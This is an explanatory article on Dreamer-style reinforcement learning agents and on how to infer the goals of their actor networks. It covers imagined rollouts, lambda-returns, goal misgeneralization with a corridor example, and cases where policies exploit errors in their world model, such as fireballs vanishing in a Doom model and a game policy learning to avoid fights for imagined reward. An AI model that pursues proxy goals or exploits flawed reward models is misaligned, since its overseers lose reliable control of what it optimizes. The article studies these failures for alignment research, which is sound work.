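# Recovering the goals of Dreamer-style actor networks trained on imagined rollouts

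## What a Dreamer agent is and what counts as its goal

Dreamer is a family of reinforcement learning agents that learn a predictive model of their environment, then train their behavior on sequences of events that the model generates. The first version learned to control simulated bodies from images (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, *Dream to Control*, 2019). DreamerV2 played Atari games (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, 2020). DreamerV3 ran with a single configuration on more than 150 tasks, including the video game Minecraft (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, 2025).

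Reinforcement learning trains an agent by reward. At each time step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets back a number, the reward, which the designer has arranged to be high when things go as the task requires. The agent's policy is the rule by which it acts: for each situation, a probability for every available action. Training tries to make the expected return large. The return is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much less:

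$$r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

In DreamerV3 γ is 0.997, at which a reward loses half its weight when it lies about 230 steps away.

In a toy example, an agent moves along a corridor of five cells with a coin in cell 5. The agent sees the whole corridor, starts each episode in one of cells 1 to 4, and can step left or right. Entering cell 5 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, all other steps give 0, and the discount is 0.9. The value of a cell under a policy is the expected return from starting there. Under the policy "always step right", cell 4 has value 1 because the next step reaches the coin. Each additional step multiplies the return by 0.9, so cells 3, 2 and 1 have values 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. No other policy does better here.

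### World model, critic and actor

A Dreamer agent learns a world model, an actor and a critic. The world model is by far the largest, with 20 million trainable parameters in DreamerV2 compared with one million each for the actor and critic. It compresses observations into a latent state, a vector with two parts, h and z. A recurrent network updates h at every step to summarize the past, while z is a random sample that brings in the current observation. A reward predictor estimates the reward from the latent state, and a continue predictor estimates whether the episode goes on. The world model can also run without observations. It then predicts z from h alone, which lets it step forward through states that the environment never produced.

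The actor is the policy, a network that maps a latent state to a probability distribution over actions. The critic estimates how much discounted reward the current actor, rather than the best possible one, will go on to collect from a given latent state. If the actor lingers in cell 4, an accurate critic gives that cell a value below 1, even though the coin is in the next cell.

Training is a loop. The actor takes actions in the environment, and the agent stores its observations, actions and rewards. The world model trains on sequences from this record. The actor and critic then learn from imagined rollouts, which start from the latent states of recorded moments and last about 15 steps. At each step, the actor picks an action and the world model predicts what follows, including the reward. The improved actor then gathers more data in the environment. Because the rollouts are short, the critic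 estimates the rewards that would have come after they end.

So the environment's reward never reaches the actor directly. It trains the reward predictor, the reward predictor labels the rollouts, and the rollouts train the actor. (In DreamerV3 the critic learns from recorded rewards as well, which opens another route, though still an indirect one.)

### Why the goal is in question

Dreamer's predecessor, PlaNet, raises fewer questions about what counts as its goal. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues described it in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (2018). It has a similar world model but no actor or critic. At every step it samples a batch of candidate action sequences, rolls each one forward in the model, and adds up the predicted rewards. It then shifts its search toward the best candidates and repeats the process several times. It carries out the first action of the resulting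 plan and starts over when the next observation arrives. This is lookahead, because the agent predicts the consequences of several courses of action at the moment of choice and uses those predictions to choose.

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, use PlaNet as an example of a policy with identifiable goals. They define a policy as planning toward internally represented goals if it consistently selects behavior by predicting whether that behavior will lead to some favored set of outcomes. PlaNet's favored outcomes can be found in its reward model, provided that the model has learned a robust representation of them.

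By design, DreamerV3 acts in the environment by sampling each action from the actor network "without lookahead", as Hafner and colleagues put it. The network takes in a latent state and outputs action probabilities. No part of it is designed to hold a description of what the actor should bring about, and neither the reward predictor nor the critic is used to choose the action. If someone edited the reward predictor to assign the coin a reward of −1, a planner like PlaNet would avoid the coin from its next step on, but a trained Dreamer actor would keep walking to it until further training on the new predictions had changed its weights.

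Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues observed in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) that once training is over, a learned policy's actions no longer depend on the objective that selected it. They distinguish the purpose for which an optimizer shaped a system from the goal, if any, that the system itself searches for ways to achieve. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything.

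An actor network could be a bottle cap in this sense, a large stock of reactions that happened to produce high returns in imagined rollouts. It could also have learned some compact form of planning in its weights. Ngo and colleagues consider it an open question how much networks without a built-in planner do this, and nothing in Dreamer's architecture settles it. The actors of DreamerV1, V2 and V3 also have no input that specifies their task. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) add one for Dreamer 4 in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, where the policy receives an embedding of the task.

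### Four things "its goal" can mean

Someone who asks for the goal of a Dreamer agent may have any of four objects in mind, and they can come apart.

The environment's reward is the function that the designer wrote. In the corridor, the agent gets a reward of 1 for entering the cell with the coin, wherever the coin is. This reward measures whether the agent is doing its job, in training or anywhere else. But it is a poor guide to what the agent will do in an unfamiliar place, because the trained actor does not use it to choose actions.

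The reward predictor's output is the better guide to which states were rewarded during training in imagination. The agent learns this predictor as a substitute for the environment's reward, and the two match only as far as the training data require. In the corridor's training data, every reward came when the agent was both in cell 5 and on the coin. A predictor that responds to the agent's position fits those data as well as one that responds to the coin, so the ambiguity can arise before the actor has learned anything.

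The actor is trained to maximize the imagined objective, which is predicted return inside the world model plus a small bonus for randomness in the actions to keep the agent exploring. Hafner and colleagues describe the artificial environment used for this training in DreamerV2. Its starting states are latent states from recorded experience, its transitions are the world model's predictions, and its rewards and episode endings come from the corresponding predictors. The imagined objective therefore depends on much more than the reward predictor. If the world model wrongly predicted that an agent could pass through a wall to reach a coin, walking into the wall would score well in imagination, even with a flawless reward predictor. This objective describes the actor's history, specifically what training selected it for.

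The behavioral objective of a trained actor is the reward function that best explains what the actor does, including in situations unlike its training. Hubinger and colleagues, who introduced the term, define it as the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning (inferring a reward function from behavior) would recover. Most people who wonder what an actor is pursuing want the behavioral objective because it predicts what the actor will do, for example in a corridor it has never seen. The other three objects interest them as evidence about it.

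Arguably every system has a behavioral objective, though it may be uninformative. For a bottle cap, it is something like "behave as a bottle cap does". In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) call behavior consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing that task well, and they note that several goals may pass this test at once. They don't require the system to represent the goal internally or desire to pursue it. Hubinger and colleagues use a separate term, mesa-objective, for an objective that a network actually uses in a search of its own. If a Dreamer actor had a mesa-objective, it would explain the actor's behavioral objective, but an actor can have an informative behavioral objective without one.

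### Proxy goals and the corridor test

When the coin is always in cell 5, watching the actor can't show whether its goal is to reach the coin or to move right. Under either goal, it earns 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1 from cells 1 to 4. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) introduces the term goal-environment ambiguity for this situation, in which two goals produce indistinguishable behavior during training and different behavior outside it.

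"Go right" is a proxy goal in this case. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a proxy goal as a reward function that induces similar optimal behavior to the true goal in most training situations but radically different behavior in some novel ones. An actor that has learned the proxy will appear to behave correctly until it meets one of those novel situations.

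This is goal misgeneralization, the competent pursuit of the wrong goal in a new setting. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a failure in which the agent continues to act capably but earns little reward, because it appears to optimize something other than the reward it trained on. Shah and colleagues add that the agent must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little tuning would get it to perform the task well. Both definitions exclude agents that simply break down. An agent that shuffles back and forth between two cells has failed to generalize, but no one could identify a goal it is pursuing. Goal misgeneralization can occur even when the training reward is correct, as it is in every episode in the corridor. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown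 and Young, 2026) treats it as part of the wider problem of predicting, from an agent's training history, how its behavior will carry over to new environments.

Now the test. The coin moves to cell 2 and the agent starts in cell 3. An actor that pursues the coin steps left and collects 1. An actor that goes right walks to cell 4 and then to cell 5, finds nothing there, and stays at the end of the corridor with a return of 0. (The setup is a stripped-down version of CoinRun, a platform game in which Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the coin always at the right-hand end.)

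Whether the two goals lead to different actions depends on the starting cell as well as the coin's position. If the agent starts in cell 1 and the coin is in cell 2, pursuing either goal means stepping right and earns 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a situation non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. Training in such situations never gives a signal against the proxy. Adding a few distinguishing situations may not be enough to remove it either. If one training episode in a hundred used the test arrangement, an actor that always steps right would lose 1 in those episodes and nothing in the rest. Its average loss would be only 0.01, so training that stops a little short of the optimum could leave the actor unchanged. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that when distinguishing situations are rare enough, a policy that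 pursues the proxy can count as approximately optimal.

Even the test arrangement does not rule out some rival explanations. From cell 3, an actor that seeks the right-hand wall, an actor that seeks cell 5, and an actor whose network outputs "right" whatever the input all move right, though the last arguably has no goal at all. The formal definition of Langosco and colleagues is meant to distinguish actors with goals from those without. It compares how well the observed trajectories fit an agent with some reward function and how well they fit a "device", a policy that follows its rule with no reward function behind it. Five cells without an obstacle provide very little evidence for that comparison.

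## How imagined rollouts train the actor, and what runs when it acts

Several explanations of an actor can fit its behavior in five cells. The training procedure is another kind of evidence, because it determines which signals reached the actor's weights and which networks still run when the agent picks an action.

### From recorded experience to imagined rollouts

A training step starts with the replay buffer, the agent's store of past experience. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, the preprint on DreamerV3, draw 16 sequences of 64 time steps from it at a time. The world model goes through each sequence in order and computes a latent state for every step:

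$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$$

Here x_t is the observation at time t, a_{t−1} is the previous action, and f is the recurrent network. The encoder q outputs a probability distribution, from which the agent samples z_t. The pair (h_t, z_t) is the latent state s_t.

Training first updates the world model's weights on these sequences. This improves its predictions of the recorded rewards and episode ends, as well as a decoder that reconstructs each observation from the model's latent state. Another network, the dynamics predictor, learns to predict z_t from h_t alone, for use in rollouts.

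The latent states of the recorded steps then become starting points for rollouts. In DreamerV2, 50 sequences of 50 steps give 2,500 starting points, and Hafner and colleagues run all the rollouts in parallel on one graphics processor. This is possible because the model predicts latent states without generating images. At each imagined step, the actor samples an action a_t from its distribution π_θ(a_t | s_t), where θ is the actor's weights. The recurrent network computes the next h, the dynamics predictor supplies the next z, and the reward and continue predictors estimate the reward and whether the episode continues. Each rollout stops after 15 steps.

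In the corridor, every recorded episode has the coin in cell 5, so every rollout starts with the coin there. The actor trains on a coin in cell 2 only if the world model generates one during a rollout.

### The lambda-return, worked in the corridor

The agent could bring in the critic's estimate of later rewards right after the first step, or add up all the predicted rewards and use the critic only at the last state. The lambda-return is a weighted mix of these two options and all those in between. With separate symbols for the discount and the continue prediction, the recursion that Hafner and colleagues give for DreamerV2 is

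$$R_t^\lambda = r_t + \gamma c_t \left[(1-\lambda)\, v(s_{t+1}) + \lambda R_{t+1}^\lambda\right], \qquad R_T^\lambda = v(s_T)$$

Here r_t is the predicted reward for the step taken at s_t, γ is the discount factor, c_t is the predicted probability that the episode continues after that step, and v(s_{t+1}) is the critic's estimate for the next state. T is the index of the last state in the rollout. At λ = 0, each return is one predicted reward plus the critic's estimate for the next state. At λ = 1, it includes every predicted reward in the rollout and uses the critic's estimate only for the last state. DreamerV1, V2 and V3 all set λ to 0.95.

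Suppose that midway through training the critic assigns values of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8 to cells 2, 3 and 4, all still below their values under the best policy. A short rollout starts in cell 2, moves right twice and ends in cell 4, with a predicted reward of 0 at both steps. The calculation runs backward from the end, writing R(4) for the return at cell 4 and so on:

$$R(4) = 0.8$$
$$R(3) = 0.9\,(0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.8) = 0.72$$
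$$R(2) = 0.9\,(0.05 \times 0.5 + 0.95 \times 0.72) \approx 0.638$$

The critic's value for cell 2 was 0.4 and the rollout's return from there was 0.638, so the step from cell 2 to cell 3 has an advantage of 0.238. The step from cell 3 to cell 4 has an advantage of 0.22. If the actor had stepped left from cell 3 and the rollout had ended in cell 2, the return would have been 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 and the advantage −0.14.

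(The journal article on DreamerV3 by Hafner and colleagues prints the current state's value where this recursion has the next state's. The preprint has the next state's. Taken literally, the journal's formula would give 0.622 instead of 0.638 at cell 2.)

The agent never touches the coin in this rollout. Both steps get credit because the critic already assigns a high value to cell 4. If the rollout had lasted one step longer and reached the coin, the reward predictor would have output 1 and the continue predictor 0, which would have removed everything after the coin from the sum. The return at cell 4 would be 1, and the return at cell 2 would rise to about 0.784.

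In long tasks, critic estimates make up most of the imagined objective. If a task gives a reward of 1 at every step and never ends, every state has a value of about 333 at DreamerV3's discount of 0.997. The 15 steps of a rollout account for less than 15 of that, or about 4 percent, and the critic provides the rest.

Hafner and colleagues tested how much this matters in DreamerV1 by training an actor without a critic, using only the predicted rewards inside the rollout. The actor was shortsighted. It did well enough on a simulated walker, which can be controlled largely by reacting to its current posture, but it failed on tasks such as the acrobot and the hopper, where the reward for an action comes much later. With 20-step rollouts, the full agent beat both the actor without a critic and PlaNet's online planning on 16 of 20 tasks and tied on the other four.

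### The critic also learns from real rewards

The agent trains the critic on the same lambda-returns. In DreamerV2 the loss is a squared error:

$$L_{\text{critic}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \tfrac{1}{2}\left(v(s_t) - \mathrm{sg}(R_t^\lambda)\right)^2$$

Here sg, for "stop gradient", means that training treats the target as a fixed number and adjusts only the critic's estimate. In the corridor rollout, the critic's value for cell 2 moves from 0.4 toward 0.638, and its value for cell 3 moves from 0.5 toward 0.72. Cell 4 has no loss term in this rollout because its target is the critic's own output.

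DreamerV3's critic predicts a probability distribution over returns instead of a single number. If half the episodes from some state give a return of 0 and half give 10, the critic can represent both outcomes. But the lambda-return uses only the distribution's average, so the actor trains on a value of 5 for that state, which contains no information about the risk.

DreamerV3's actor learns only from imagined rollouts, but its critic also learns from recorded trajectories. Hafner and colleagues first say that both learn purely in imagination, as descriptions of Dreamer often do, but they later add a second critic loss on recorded trajectories, with a weight of 0.3 against 1 for the imagined ones. This loss is meant to improve the critic where rewards are hard to predict. According to PyTorch's *DreamerV3 in a nutshell*, the documentation of a separate implementation, its target combines the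 reward the environment actually gave with an imagined return starting from the next recorded state.

This loss lets real rewards affect the actor without going through the reward predictor. Suppose the predictor in the corridor output 0 everywhere and the actor always stepped right. Imagined rollouts through the coin would train the critic toward 0 at cell 4, while the recorded episodes would train it toward 1. If both kinds of data covered the cell equally often, the critic would settle near 0.3/1.3, or about 0.23. The actor would then be trained to approach cell 4, at least by rollouts that stopped there, even though the reward predictor gave the coin no reward. Someone who examined only a DreamerV3 agent's reward predictor could therefore miss part of what its actor was trained on.

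### How the objective reaches the actor's weights

The three versions of Dreamer all aim for high lambda-returns, but they differ in how a return changes the actor.

DreamerV1 uses calculus. Its actions are continuous quantities such as torques, and every network between an action and the resulting return is differentiable. For the effect of a single action on a later return, the chain of slopes is

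$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial R}{\partial s_{t+1}} \cdot \frac{\partial s_{t+1}}{\partial a_t} \cdot \frac{\partial a_t}{\partial \theta}$$

From right to left, the factors are how the action changes with the actor's weights, how the predicted next state changes with the action, and how the return changes with that state. The last of these includes the slopes of the reward predictor and the critic. Gradients can't normally pass through the actor's sampling step, so DreamerV1 computes each action as a smooth function of the actor's output and a separately drawn random number.

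For example, an agent in a corridor might choose the length of its step. If the world model and critic predict that a slightly longer step would raise the return by 0.3 per unit of length, this gradient pushes the actor toward longer steps, even if no rollout contained one.

The method known as Reinforce needs no slopes from the world model. It samples an action, computes the advantage, and makes the action more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The change in the weights is proportional to

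$$\left(R_t^\lambda - v(s_t)\right) \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The gradient on the right is the direction in weight space that makes the sampled action more probable. The advantage scales the step along that direction, and its sign determines whether the update makes the action more or less probable. Suppose the actor steps right from cell 2 with probability 0.6. With an advantage of 0.238 and a step size of 1 on the log-odds, one update raises that probability to about 0.623.

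DreamerV2's loss function has room for both methods:

$$L_{\text{actor}} = \mathbb{E} \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \left[ -\rho \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, \mathrm{sg}\!\left(R_t^\lambda - v(s_t)\right) - (1-\rho) R_t^\lambda - \eta\, \mathrm{H}[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)] \right]$$

The symbol 𝔼 denotes an average over rollouts, ρ sets the mix of the first two terms, H is the entropy of the action distribution (a measure of its randomness), and η is the weight on that entropy. The first term is Reinforce, and the second backpropagates gradients through the dynamics. DreamerV2's latent states contain discrete variables, which can't be differentiated, so on the backward pass the second term treats each discrete sample as if it were the vector of probabilities it was drawn from. This approximation biases the gradient but keeps its variance low, while Reinforce is unbiased and noisy. In their main settings,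 Hafner and colleagues used one or the other. Reinforce worked substantially better on Atari, where they set ρ to 1, and backpropagation worked substantially better for continuous control, where they set ρ to 0.

The journal version of DreamerV3 uses Reinforce for all actions. The original preprint kept backpropagation for continuous actions, and PyTorch's *DreamerV3ActorLoss* still uses it for continuous policies that allow it. Anyone examining a DreamerV3 actor that controls a robot has to check which version trained it.

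The difference matters for the actor's goal because backpropagation passes on more information than Reinforce. For a body with 12 action dimensions, backpropagation delivers 12 slopes per action, while Reinforce delivers a single number. Two reward predictors for the corridor, one that responds to the coin and one that responds to cell 5, might give the same outputs on every imagined state. They would then produce the same advantages, and a Reinforce actor with the same random seed would end up with identical weights under either of them. With backpropagation, the predictors' slopes would have to match as well, and a predictor that responds to the coin could easily have different slopes from one that responds to position. A DreamerV1 actor might therefore carry some trace of how its reward predictor computed its outputs, while in the journal version of DreamerV3 the actor's updates contain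 no such information. No one appears to have tested whether that trace is detectable. Under either method, the update contains no description of an outcome to bring about.

### Return scaling and the entropy bonus

DreamerV3 adjusts the advantage before using it. The actor's loss in the journal article is, with brackets added,

$$L_{\text{actor}} = -\sum_{t} \left[ \mathrm{sg}\!\left(\frac{R_t^\lambda - v(s_t)}{\max(1, S)}\right) \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) + \eta\, \mathrm{H}[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)] \right]$$

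S is the distance from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the returns in a batch, smoothed over time, so a few extreme rollouts barely affect it. Dividing by S lets Hafner and colleagues use the same entropy weight, η = 0.0003, on all their tasks. The denominator is always at least 1, so the agent scales large returns down but never scales small ones up. Scaling small returns up would amplify noise when rewards are rare.

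In the corridor all returns lie between 0 and 1, so the denominator is 1 and the advantage stays at 0.238. If the coin's reward were 100 and the spread of returns were 50, the advantage would be 23.8 and the actor would train on 23.8 / 50 = 0.476. If the reward were 1,000, both the advantage and the spread would be ten times larger, and the actor would again train on 0.476. As long as the spread stays above 1, multiplying all rewards by a constant leaves the actor's training unchanged, so studying the actor cannot reveal that constant. The relative sizes of rewards within a task still affect the actor's training.

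Very small rewards make the actor's choices more random. Suppose the coin's reward is 0.001. An agent in cell 4 collects 0.001 if it steps right, and 0.00081 if it steps left before heading for the coin. The difference of 0.00019 is smaller than the entropy weight, and the loss is lowest when the actor steps right only about 65 percent of the time. If the reward were 1, the same calculation would give a probability indistinguishable from 100 percent. An actor whose choices look partly random may therefore have an ordinary goal and a reward too small to outweigh the entropy bonus.

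DreamerV3's Minecraft reward has a small component of this kind. Hafner and colleagues give a reward of 1 for each of 12 milestones on the way to a diamond, subtract 0.01 for every heart of health lost and add 0.01 for every heart restored. They did not investigate whether the health terms help. These terms could have little effect on the actor's weights, even though a designer might read "avoid injury" off the reward function. Any stronger pressure to avoid injury would come from the milestones, because a dead player collects no more of them.

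DreamerV3 keeps a discrete actor slightly random by mixing 1 percent of a uniform distribution into its output. In the corridor, even a perfectly trained actor steps left an average of once in 200 steps, so a single odd action is weak evidence about its goal. DreamerV1 has no entropy bonus because Hafner and colleagues found it unnecessary. They instead add random noise to the actions when collecting data, so the actor's objective in imagination is only predicted return.

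### What runs when the agent acts

Most of these components do not run when a trained agent acts. At every time step, the recurrent network updates h from the previous latent state and action, the encoder produces z from h and the new observation, and the actor turns the latent state into action probabilities. The agent samples an action and keeps the latent state for the next step. PyTorch's acting policy consists of the recurrent network, the encoder and the actor.

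| Part of the agent | What it does for the actor's training | Runs when the agent acts |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Computes z from recorded observations | Yes |
| Recurrent network | Updates h, in recorded sequences and in rollouts | Yes |
| Actor | Chooses the imagined actions | Yes |
| Dynamics predictor | Supplies z in rollouts, where there are no observations | No |
| Reward predictor | Labels imagined steps with rewards | No |
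| Continue predictor | Predicts whether the imagined episode goes on | No |
| Critic | Estimates rewards beyond the rollout and sets the baseline for advantages | No |
| Decoder | Helps shape the latent state; plays no part in rollouts | No |

An agent that is only acting does not need anything in the bottom five rows. The reward predictor and the critic reflect how the actor was trained, but whether they describe what it does now has to be tested.

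The actor needs the networks in the top two rows. Its input is a latent state, a vector whose entries have meaning only in combination with the encoder and recurrent network that produced them. If someone swapped in a differently trained world model, the same actor would receive states encoded in a different way and would probably produce nonsense. Any goal the actor has is therefore a property of all three running networks together.

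The actor also has no memory of its own. In DreamerV2 and V3 it is an ordinary feedforward network that starts afresh at every step, so anything that depends on earlier events has to come through the latent state. Suppose the lights in the corridor went out once the agent had seen the coin. Only h could preserve where the coin was. The actor's loss doesn't train h, since the world model stays fixed while the actor learns. The actor can only make use of distinctions that other losses have put there, mainly those for reconstructing observations and predicting what comes next. (In DreamerV3 the critic's loss on recorded data can shape the latent state too, according to PyTorch.)

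The encoder limits the actor in the same way. The coin never moved during training, so an encoder could leave out the coin's position without performing any worse. No setting of the actor's weights would then make the agent follow the coin to cell 2.

### Dreamer 4 adds human play as a second source

In DreamerV1, V2 and V3 the actor starts from random weights and learns only from imagined returns and the entropy bonus. This changes in Dreamer 4, which Hafner and colleagues trained for Minecraft on 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without letting it interact with the game.

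Training has three phases. In the first, a large transformer learns to predict the video from past frames and actions. In the second, the researchers add a policy output and a reward output to it. The policy learns to imitate the players' actions (behavior cloning), and the reward output learns to predict whether the player has just accomplished a given task. In the third, the policy trains on imagined rollouts, much as in earlier versions, with a new critic and the transformer's weights frozen. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, compares this recipe to that of large language models, which learn from a large body of human data before reinforcement learning adjusts them.

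Before the third phase, the researchers save a frozen copy of the cloned policy. The policy's loss then has three parts:

$$L = \frac{1-\alpha}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-} \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \;-\; \frac{\alpha}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+} \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \;+\; \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{KL}\!\left[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_i)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{prior}}\right]$$

D⁺ contains the imagined steps whose advantage was zero or positive, and D⁻ contains those whose advantage was negative. |D⁺| and |D⁻| are the numbers of steps in each, and N is the total. The first two parts make actions in D⁻ less likely and actions in D⁺ more likely, with equal weight because α is 0.5. Only the sign of the advantage matters, so an action that beat the critic's estimate by 0.238 gets the same weight as one that beat it by 0.002. In DreamerV3, by contrast, the relative sizes of advantages affect the strength of each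 update.

The third part holds the policy near the clone. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the current policy's action probabilities are from those of the frozen clone, π_prior. Its weight, β, is 0.3. Suppose training pushes the policy to take an action 99 percent of the time. The weighted penalty is about 0.19 if the clone takes that action half the time, and about 2.0 if the clone takes it once in a thousand times. The policy can therefore easily become more consistent about actions people often took, but it needs sustained pressure from the reward to adopt actions they almost never took.

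Hafner told TalkRL, a podcast on reinforcement learning, that this term keeps the policy from exploiting the world model in situations the recordings don't cover. The agent had tried in imagination to craft pickaxes from materials that don't work in the real game, and the model had predicted that it would succeed.

The finished agent reached the stone pickaxe in over 90 percent of 1,000 test episodes, the iron pickaxe in 29 percent and a diamond in 0.7 percent. Imagination training improved on cloning at every milestone, with larger gains at harder ones. During evaluation, the agent is given a fixed sequence of prompts for the intermediate tasks on the way to a diamond. Part of the long-range plan is therefore outside the network, and the order in which the agent pursues the tasks is not evidence that it has a plan of its own.

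The cloned policy makes it harder to infer Dreamer 4's goals. Suppose the recorded players habitually placed torches as they dug, and no task rewarded torches. Reinforcement learning would do little to remove the habit unless it slowed the agent down, and the penalty for diverging from the cloned policy would help preserve it. An observer who inferred a reward function from the agent's behavior might conclude that it values torches. The observer could test this conclusion by comparing the agent with the frozen copy of the cloned policy. If the copy places torches just as often in the same situations, imitation is enough to explain the habit.

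## How far the trained actor departs from its imagined objective

The actor in DreamerV1, V2 and V3 learns without imitation, so its imagined objective is evidence of its goal. An investigator could look up which states the world model predicts to be rewarding and assume that the actor seeks them out. This method can fail in two ways. The world model may be mistaken about the environment, in which case the actor learns to seek states that are rewarding only in imagination. The actor may also do worse than its model would allow and miss rewards that the model predicts correctly.

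Suppose the corridor's world model wrongly predicts that an agent stepping left from cell 1 lands in cell 5, where the coin is. In imagination, going left from cell 1 earns 1, compared with 0.729 for going right. From cell 2, going left earns 0.9, compared with 0.81 for going right. Training would produce an actor that goes left from both cells. In the real corridor, it would push against the left wall and collect nothing. The actor would be following the shortest route to the coin in its model, but an observer might conclude that its goal is to reach the wall.

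Dreamer's training loop would normally fix this error. The agent would store its failed attempts at the wall, the world model would train on them, and later rollouts would no longer lead from cell 1 to cell 5. The error lasts only if training stops early or no new data arrive.

### Fireballs that vanish in imagination

The standard term for this is model exploitation. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes a case that predates Dreamer. The agent played a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters shoot fireballs from across a room. Its score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played by a random policy, trained a world model on them, then trained a controller with 1,088 parameters entirely inside that model.

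In some imagined games the monsters never fired, because the controller had learned to move in a way that kept the model from generating fireballs. If one began to form, the controller's movements made it disappear, which they could not do in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the model was only approximate and that the controller received the model's hidden state as input, which is like having access to a game engine's internal memory. A Dreamer actor has similar access, since its input is the latent state.

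To remedy this, they made the imagined game more random. At every step the model samples the next latent state from a distribution, and a temperature setting controls how much the samples vary. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in 100 real games.

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
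| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random policy | – | 210 |

The two controllers with the highest imagined scores were no better than random play in the real game. At a temperature of 1.15, the imagined game was harder than the real one, and the controller did better in the real game than in training.

The failure at temperature 0.10 has a different cause from the vanishing fireballs. The model was almost deterministic at that setting, and its monsters didn't fire, no matter what the agent did. Nearly every policy got a perfect score, so training had no basis for favoring one over another. The controller therefore didn't learn a strange aim that would explain its behavior.

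### A policy whose play mirrors its model

*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (Kieto, 2026) compared a world model's errors with a policy's behavior in much more detail. The policy plays a game in which two teams of five heroes fight over lanes and towers. Unlike a Dreamer actor, it learned through PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, in imagined episodes of 1,400 time steps, nearly a hundred times as long as Dreamer's rollouts. Against the game's built-in policy, it won 421 of 600 real test matches from one side of the map and none from the other, where the built-in policy also loses every match against itself.

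Kieto ran the world model on the policy's games and counted how often the model predicted each kind of event. The table shows these counts alongside the policy's play in the real game.

| Event | Predicted events per real event | Policy's real play | Opponent's real play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower falls | 1.06 | Takes 9.95 towers per game | 6.2 |
| Hero deaths | 0.42 | 3.3 deaths per kill | About 0.8 |
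| Stuns | 0.17 | A stun precedes 7% of kills | 26% |
| Heals | 0.91, mostly at the wrong moments | Reaches 0.13 allies per heal | 0.83 |

An observer might infer that this policy values towers and is indifferent to its teammates. The table suggests another explanation. Well-timed heals and stuns barely existed in the world where the policy trained, so it had little opportunity to learn their use. Heroes in that world also survived fights that would kill them in the real game. (The final policy trained without a penalty for dying, which could explain its recklessness. But an earlier policy, trained with the penalty, died almost as often: 29.1 times per game compared with 30.7.)

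As Kieto says, the link between the model's accuracy and the policy's play is still an inference. One could test it directly by, for example, improving how well the model predicts stuns and seeing whether the policy starts using them. Two observations don't fit the simplest version of this account. The model predicts twice as many ability casts as really occur, yet the policy casts at about the opponent's rate. The policy also had the same broad strategy before Kieto retrained the model.

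The retraining was necessary because the policy kept collapsing. In two early runs it rose to about 30 wins in 60 real games, then fell to between zero and eight within four to six updates. During one collapse, imagined reward had a correlation of only 0.23 with real wins, while real kills and deaths had correlations above 0.8. The policy was learning to stop fighting, because the model gave too much reward for gaining experience safely. Combined with the penalty for dying, this made avoiding fights earn high imagined reward. The behavior resembled caution, and none of the quantities Kieto measured inside the model revealed it.

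The original model was accurate on its training data, but in the policy's own games it predicted 1.79 times as many tower falls as occurred. Continuous retraining on the policy's latest games reduced this ratio to 1.16. (The table's figure of 1.06 comes from shorter test windows.) To measure the effect of retraining, Kieto froze the old and new models and trained the same policy further in each. The policy won 49.0 percent of real games after training in the old model and 58.2 percent after training in the new one. The full system also penalized the policy for moving away from its best version so far, much as Dreamer 4 keeps its policy close to a clone of human players. In an experiment with one run per condition, this penalty alone prevented the collapse.

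### Predicted and actual returns in Dreamer agents

Dreamer's design gives the actor less opportunity to exploit errors in the world model. Its imagined rollouts are short and start from recorded experience, and the actor keeps supplying new data as it improves. In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) compared predicted and actual returns for a first-generation Dreamer agent to which they had added a planner. On Acrobot Swingup, where the agent swings a two-link pendulum upright, the returns differed little over three training runs with ten test episodes each. Spieler and Behnke suggest that the short prediction horizon helped, as did replanning at every step, which a plain actor doesn't do. They also caution that models of other tasks may be less accurate.

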